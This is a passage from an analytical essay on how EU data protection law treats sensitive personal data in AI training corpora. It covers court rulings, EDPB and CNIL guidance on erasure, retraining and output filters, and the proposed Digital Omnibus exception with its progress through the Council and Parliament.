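The exception doesn't cover what users reveal about others. The court held that, for those people, the ban takes effect only once they ask for their data to be removed. It drew on a 2019 Court of Justice ruling that a search engine must deal with sensitive data when somebody asks it to remove a link, not before it indexes the page.

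This is the strongest judicial support developers have, and there is a good practical reason for it. Meta was not trying to find out who was ill or how anyone voted. If the ban applied in full from the start, a company could hardly train on any large collection of ordinary conversation, since people constantly mention their friends' health and beliefs. A request also gives the developer information it lacks, because the person can point to the post. In a comparable example from the French data protection authority's guidance, someone tells a developer that its training set contains sensitive data about them and can then require deletion.

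The drawback is that a request must arrive before training to keep the model from learning from the post. A later request removes the post from the dataset, but the model doesn't change until the developer retrains it.

The ruling also has limited authority. It came from urgent proceedings, in which the court decides quickly based on what each side can show to be credible, and nobody could appeal. The consumer organisation said it would consider a full lawsuit. Freshfields calls the decision convincing, but Hamburg's data protection commissioner disagreed and had opened its own urgent proceedings, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported that month. Those proceedings did not stop Meta from starting on 27 May.

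### When sensitive data cannot be separated

An earlier Court of Justice judgment, also about Meta, supports the opposite conclusion. In 2023 the court ruled that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, it may not use the set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. The EDPB repeated this rule in Opinion 28/2024. It did not analyse special category data in that opinion, but it told regulators to consider the rule when an AI model involves such data.

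This makes it dangerous for a developer to argue that removal is infeasible. If it says it cannot separate the medical details from the rest of its corpus, it is describing the situation in which the ban covers the whole corpus. Read literally, the rule would also apply to a developer whose excellent filter missed one item. No filter described so far could catch every item across billions of web pages. The Cologne court's search-engine comparison is one way around the problem, and a proposed EU rule is another.

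The exception for public data is also narrower than it sounds. Under the 2023 judgment, it depends on whether the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public. A user who posts publicly about her own illness probably meets this test, but if she posts about her brother's illness, he does not.

In December 2025 the Court of Justice went further in a case about a false advert that someone had posted on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. The advert claimed that a woman offered sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025). Russmedia took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

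The marketplace should have checked adverts before publishing them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). It must identify adverts that contain sensitive data, then check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. The law firm Reed Smith describes this as a move from reacting to complaints towards preventing the harm.

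The court ruled only on marketplaces, and applying the duty to verify consent to billions of web pages would be a large step. Russmedia could ask the advertiser for identification, while a developer that copies web pages has nobody to ask. An advert also exposes the woman to every visitor, but a model may never reproduce the information about her.

The duty to identify sensitive content is easier to carry over to AI training, because it is a classification task and the court required it of a company that handles many texts written by strangers. Russmedia also weakens the argument that a company may always wait until the affected person complains. About six months earlier, the Cologne court had taken that approach to people mentioned in others' posts. A court hearing Meta's case today would have to explain why training resembles a search engine more than a marketplace.

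### What regulators can order once a model exists

The European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, after the Irish data protection authority asked what the consequences are if a company unlawfully trains a model on personal data. The consequences depend partly on whether the finished model still contains personal data.

Developers sometimes argue that a model holds only numbers, not information about people. The EDPB replied that a model's parameters can retain personal data that somebody could later extract. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could get training subjects' data by analysing the parameters or asking the model questions. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering everyone who might gain access to the model. An open-weight model would need to pass stricter tests than one that only a company's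 own staff can use, and passing is evidence of resistance only to the known attacks tested.

If a model passes and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. Filtering data before training, removing duplicates and using training methods that limit memorisation can help a model to pass. An output filter can make it harder to get personal data by questioning the model, but it doesn't stop someone who has the parameters from extracting the data.

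If the model does contain personal data, regulators can fine the developer, restrict the use of the data or order the deletion of the unlawful part of the dataset. If that part cannot be deleted on its own, they can order the deletion of the entire dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. They may take into account that the developer could fix the breach by retraining the model.

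The EDPB lists technical and financial feasibility among the factors in choosing a remedy, along with the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach and the amount of data. High costs can therefore help a developer when the regulator chooses a remedy, as they helped Experian. But if a developer proves that it cannot remove particular records, the regulator can no longer order the mildest form of deletion and must choose between a weaker remedy, such as a fine, and a much more destructive one.

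The opinion suggests more modest measures for the period before training. Developers can skip websites on sensitive subjects, respect robots.txt files, keep a list of people who object to having their data collected, and wait for some time between collecting the data and using it. The waiting period makes removal requests easier to meet, because until training begins, developers can remove a page by deleting a file, without having to repeat any training.

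### When retraining is too much to ask

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has given the most detailed account of how cost affects individual requests. It first published its recommendations in February 2025, according to the National Law Review's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on AI and GDP* (2025). The English version is *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026).

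The CNIL treats requests about training data much like requests about any other large dataset. A developer does not have to keep names just to find people later. It can tell someone that it is unable to identify them, but it must let them supply more information. For a web corpus too large to search by keyword, the CNIL suggests asking for the URLs of the relevant pages and keeping an index of URLs, as Common Crawl does. The developer can then find a page without running a classifier over the corpus, although it would need separate URLs to find copies on other sites.

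A request about a finished model takes more work. The developer may first have to find out whether the model has learned anything about the person. The CNIL recommends using a set of test prompts and says the developer can ask for the prompts that produced the data. The developer also has to check where the chatbot's answer came from. If it came from a web search or a connected database, the operator can remove the source without changing the model.

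If the model itself is the source, the CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm disclosure could do against the cost and difficulty of complying. In one of its examples, the developer may in principle refuse to erase a public figure from a large language model trained on many public sources, which would require very expensive retraining. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution even though the person never objected to being in the training data.

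The CNIL's position is more generous to developers than the taskforce's remark about impossibility. Article 17 of the GDPR has no general exception for the cost of erasure. The CNIL takes cost into account by balancing the person's rights against the company's freedom to do business, and a court might not accept that reasoning in every case. The CNIL also warns that its position depends on the state of the art, so developers may later have to grant requests that they can refuse now.

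Developers can reduce the computing time needed per request by grouping requests together before retraining, as the CNIL suggests. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. Repeating that for one person would be absurd, but if 10,000 requests shared a single run, each would account for 210 chip-hours. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, the extra work would be little more than finding and deleting the pages. The GDPR normally allows a month to answer a request and up to three months for complex ones. That is short for a large training run, so the CNIL accepts output filters in the meantime.

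It accepts them for longer if retraining would still be disproportionate and the developer shows that users cannot get around them. It prefers a general rule that detects and masks personal data over a list of people who have complained. Such a list is sensitive in itself, and if a chatbot stops responding at one name, users can infer that the person with that name probably objected. A general rule would also have given OpenAI an alternative to blocking everything about Schrems.

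Output filters work only if someone operates them. The CNIL notes that the most robust ones are part of the system around the model, not the model itself. A developer that releases a model's parameters can supply a filter and require users to install updated versions, but cannot make sure that they do. Filtering before training therefore matters more for open-weight models, for personal data as well as weapons knowledge. The CNIL similarly advises developers to anonymise the training data first and, if that isn't possible, to try to make sure that the finished model is anonymous.

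### Watermarked pictures in Getty Images v Stability AI

The High Court heard evidence about a small example of filtering in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), an English copyright and trade mark case. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI because Stable Diffusion had been trained on Getty's pictures and sometimes produced images with Getty's or iStock's watermark. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025.

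Stability took steps to remove watermarked pictures from the training data for later versions of the model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the expert witnesses accepted that this would not completely prevent watermarks from appearing. A filter can miss faint or cropped watermarks, even though they should be easy to find because they are visible and fairly standard in form. A model may also need only a few examples to learn something so repetitive.

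After Getty sued, Stability also blocked the prompts that had allegedly produced copies of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped that part of its claim, having in effect obtained the remedy it wanted. Blocking works well for a known list of prompts on a service the developer runs, but people could still enter those prompts into a downloaded copy of the model.

The judge found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks, though the infringement was historic and "extremely limited". Stability argued that users controlled what the model produced. Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that she disagreed, partly because Stability had chosen the training data. Users could not control whether a watermark appeared.

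Getty lost its remaining copyright claim because the judge found that the model's parameters did not store copies of Getty's photographs. The EDPB applies a different test, whether somebody could obtain personal data from a model, so the ruling does not contradict its position. Both experts agreed that a model can sometimes reproduce a picture from its training data, most likely because the data contained duplicates. OpenAI had removed duplicates from DALL·E 2's training data three years earlier.

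## The proposed EU rule on sensitive data in AI training sets

EU law forbids most uses of special category data, but any large web corpus contains some, because people write online about their own and other people's health, religion and politics. Under the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on bulk collection, a whole dataset may be unlawful if it contains one sensitive item that the company cannot separate out. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (ztfr.eu, 2026), a commentary by a privacy specialist, concludes that a strict reading of the ban would make large-scale AI training permanently illegal.

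On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for developers that try to keep sensitive data out of their models. The proposal could also excuse a developer from removing sensitive data if removal would take "disproportionate effort", a phrase the GDPR now uses mainly to excuse companies from notifying people. The proposal had not become law by early December 2026.

### What the Commission proposed

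The exception is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the Commission presents as a simplification of the EU's digital laws. A new Article 9(2)(k) of the GDPR would add the development and operation of AI to the exceptions from the ban on using special category data. A new Article 9(5) would set the conditions, which the Council of European Dentists reproduces in a critique, CED's *Digital Omnibus on GDPR*. A developer would have to do the following:

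1. Avoid the data. It must take appropriate organisational and technical measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing special category data.
2. Remove what it finds. If it still identifies such data in a dataset used for training, validation or testing, or in the AI system or model itself, it must remove them.
3. Protect what it cannot reasonably remove. If removal "requires disproportionate effort", it must effectively protect the data, without undue delay, from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties.

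The Commission explains the exception in recital 33, a passage of the preamble that would guide courts in interpreting the new articles. The recital's one example of disproportionate effort is having to re-engineer a model to remove sensitive data it has memorised. The recital gives no example in which removing data from a dataset would be disproportionate.

The recital also limits the exception to sensitive data that the developer does not need. A company that wants patient records to train a diagnostic model would have to rely on an existing exception, such as the patients' explicit consent.

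A developer that met all these conditions would still need a legal basis for using personal data, such as the "legitimate interest" that Meta relied on in Cologne. The Commission proposed a separate provision, Article 88c, to confirm that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest.

### Health records found before and after training

Suppose a developer collects a billion web pages to train a chatbot. A clinic has mistakenly published 3,000 letters about its patients, and the developer's crawler copies them.

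The duty to avoid sensitive data applies from the start. To meet it, the developer might skip patient forums and hospital websites, and run a classifier over the pages it collects. If these measures were appropriate but missed the letters, the developer could still rely on the exception, which is the biggest difference from a strict reading of the 2023 ruling. A developer that took no measures could not rely on the exception.

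If an engineer finds one of the letters in a sample before training starts, the developer must remove it. The other letters are easy to find because they come from the same website, and a text search would find most copies on other sites. Deleting them takes little work and doesn't affect any model, so the developer would struggle to show that the effort is disproportionate.

If nobody notices the letters until the finished chatbot reproduces one in a reply to a user, the developer should still delete them from its stored dataset, because its next model may otherwise learn them too. But to remove them reliably from the current model, the developer would have to retrain it without them.

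This kind of retraining is close to the Commission's example, so the developer could probably keep the model and protect the patients in another way. It might add a filter that checks the chatbot's answers for medical details about identifiable people. The developer would have to add the filter quickly and be able to show that users could not easily get around it.

A filter would not be enough if the developer wanted to release the model's parameters, because publishing them could make the data available to third parties. A developer that found the letters before an open-weight release might therefore have to retrain the model or keep it private.

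### What "identifies" leaves open

The duty to remove applies only to data that the developer "identifies", so a developer that searches less will have less to remove. The duty to avoid sensitive data is meant to prevent this, and recital 33 calls for appropriate measures throughout a model's life cycle. The recital also refers to the developer's capabilities, which suggests that a large company with good detectors would have to do more than a small one. But the Commission did not set a minimum share of sensitive data that developers must find, or say how often they must search.

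It is also unclear whether a classifier's flag counts as identification. Suppose a million of the billion pages contain sensitive data, and a classifier has 90% recall and 10% precision. It flags 9 million pages, of which 900,000 are sensitive. If a flag counts, the developer must delete those 900,000, most easily by deleting everything flagged, which is less than 1% of the corpus. If only confirmed cases count, people would have to check the flagged pages, which would take 150,000 hours at one minute each.

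A developer might call that much checking disproportionate, but a regulator could reply that deleting all 9 million pages would take less work. The developer would then have to argue that the 8.1 million harmless pages are too valuable to lose, which could have some merit because they might include much of the corpus's writing on medicine or religion. The 100,000 sensitive pages that the classifier missed could stay in the corpus until someone identified them.

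The range of data to look for is wide. According to CED, the Court of Justice has held that even an order for non-prescription pharmacy medicines is health data if it allows conclusions about a person's health. CED feared that the Omnibus would end this protection for information that a company infers. But Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the Commission had dropped that idea and that the final proposal left the definition of special category data unchanged.

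Political opinions are special category data too. Taken literally, the duty to remove would cover a page that names a politician's party, even though a general chatbot should be able to provide that information. To keep such pages, the developer would probably rely on the existing exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The developer would still have to distinguish the politician from a private person whose views a neighbour has posted online.

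### What "disproportionate" leaves open

The proposal defines neither "disproportionate effort" nor effective protection, as ztfr.eu points out. Under California's regulations, a business must compare its effort with the effect on the person who made the request. The Commission's example mentions only the work of re-engineering a model, not how sensitive the data are or how easily someone could extract them. A regulator could still consider both, because deciding whether effort is disproportionate requires comparing it with something.

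CED objects that a developer could always call retraining a multimillion-dollar model an unreasonable burden, leaving health data in the model permanently. This is a serious risk with a finished model, because the recital treats re-engineering as the main example of disproportionate effort. It is much less serious with a dataset, where the developer can delete a file. The developer may also lose this excuse when it trains a successor from scratch, because leaving out the 3,000 letters then adds almost nothing to the cost.

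Because removing data costs more after training than before, developers have an incentive to delay searching for it. A developer that searches early has to delete what it finds, while one that waits until the model is finished may be able to keep it. The tribunal in Experian's case refused to let a company benefit from costs it had allowed to build up. A regulator could similarly find that a developer that postponed an easy search had not taken appropriate measures, and so could not use the exception.

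CED also doubts that a developer can show that a model did not use a particular health record to produce an answer. If the law required that the record have no influence on any output, only retraining the model without the record would be certain to comply. A more workable reading is that outputs must not reveal the record's contents. Developers could test for that, but a test can show only that the prompts they tried did not reveal the contents.

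### Support and objections

The Commission justifies the exception by saying that the ban should not "disproportionately hinder" the development and operation of AI. The practical case for the exception is strong, because no known detector finds every sensitive passage in a web corpus. Under a rule that required complete removal, a careful developer would be treated much like a careless one. If regulators didn't enforce that rule, it would also do little for patients. An exception that depends on real effort would at least give developers a legal reason to filter.

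Industry groups have pushed for more far-reaching simplification, according to ztfr.eu. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, supports reform but complains that governments were cutting the binding text and lengthening the recitals. He argues that this gives more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. He is criticizing the whole package, but his point applies well to this exception because someone will have to decide what "disproportionate" means.

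Privacy groups want less change. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed EU governments' decision to drop several proposals from their draft, including one that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. But EDRi warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that "dangerous risks remain". The governments kept the AI exception.

CED also objects on principle that recital 33 would let unnecessary sensitive data remain in a model, whereas the GDPR normally allows a company to process only the data it needs. That is true, but the developer of a trained model would otherwise have to withdraw or retrain it. The objection is strongest when the developer could have removed the data earlier.

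In comments to the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, Latvia argued that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. For example, a company that compiled the same web pages as an AI developer, but for a search index, could not use the AI exception, although it would have much the same difficulty finding sensitive data.

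The EU's data protection bodies took a more measured position on the exception than on other parts of the package. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion in February 2026. In their press release, they urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Conference slides titled *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* list what appear to be the opinion's main points, including a request to clarify the scope of an exception for "incidental or residual processing" of sensitive data in AI, rather than delete it.

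### How the Council narrowed the exception

Governments kept the exception but tightened it. Cyprus, which chaired the talks in the first half of 2026, proposed a draft that excluded data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Under that draft, a developer could not use the exception to train on what people tell a chatbot about their health. This limit is sensible because the developer runs the service and can choose not to save those conversations for training.

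By mid-2026, as ztfr.eu describes, the Council had made four further changes:

- The exception would cover only sensitive data that remain in a dataset incidentally and residually, not data that a developer collects on purpose.
- A developer could skip deletion only if it was impossible or "manifestly disproportionate", and would then have to protect the data against any further processing or use for other purposes.
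- It would have to check regularly that its safeguards worked.
- It would have to document the safeguards and their results over the AI system's whole life cycle.

The documentation would help a regulator deal with a developer that had delayed its search, because the records should show when it looked and what it found. The word "manifestly" would also make the plea harder to use in borderline cases. But if a model's parameters contain a patient's letter, running the model might count as processing the letter, and a literal ban on further processing could then stop the developer from using the model at all. The negotiators presumably meant something narrower, since otherwise the exception would be useless for finished models.

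The Council's negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), keeps the exception. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the exception covers only incidental, leftover data and that a company must delete any such data it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. This summary doesn't mention disproportionate effort as a ground for not deleting data, but it is too brief to show that the Council dropped that ground.

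The Council's October position also restored the Commission's article on legitimate interest, as Article 88bis. In June, the Cyprus Presidency had moved the idea to a recital, explaining in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) that an AI-specific article could create a special regime. In *AI* (2026), noyb called the restored article "digital expropriation" and argued that AI companies' profits would usually prevail over people's privacy. Cornelißen interprets it less drastically, saying that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, who would keep their right to object.

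The Council also left the definition of personal data unchanged but added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them. A developer that bought coded patient records might therefore not need the exception for sensitive data, as long as it could not identify the patients. Buying free-text records would be risky, because other details in them could still identify a patient.

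### Where Parliament and the Council stand

The Council and the European Parliament must both agree to the exception, and Parliament had not adopted its position by early December 2026. Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees, which share responsibility for the proposal, published a joint draft report on 25 June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes the draft as largely preserving safeguards for people's rights over their data. Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

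Parliament may struggle to agree on a position. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that its political camps were still far apart. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. It must do so before it can begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission, and any of the wording could still change.

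In June, a group of governments led by Germany obtained more time to examine the package, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia later voted against the Council's October position. Germany's reported complaints were mainly about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote is not good evidence that it opposes the AI exception.

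The Omnibus package also included a separate amendment to the EU's AI Act. Parliament voted on the amendment on 16 June (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it has been in force since July 2026. It postponed some of the AI Act's deadlines and did not create the GDPR exception. Article 4a of the Commission's proposal for the amendment also dealt with sensitive data, but it would let developers use such data deliberately to detect and correct bias.

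Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect, developers cannot rely on Articles 9(2)(k) and 9(5). A developer that finds patients' letters in its corpus today must comply with the existing GDPR.
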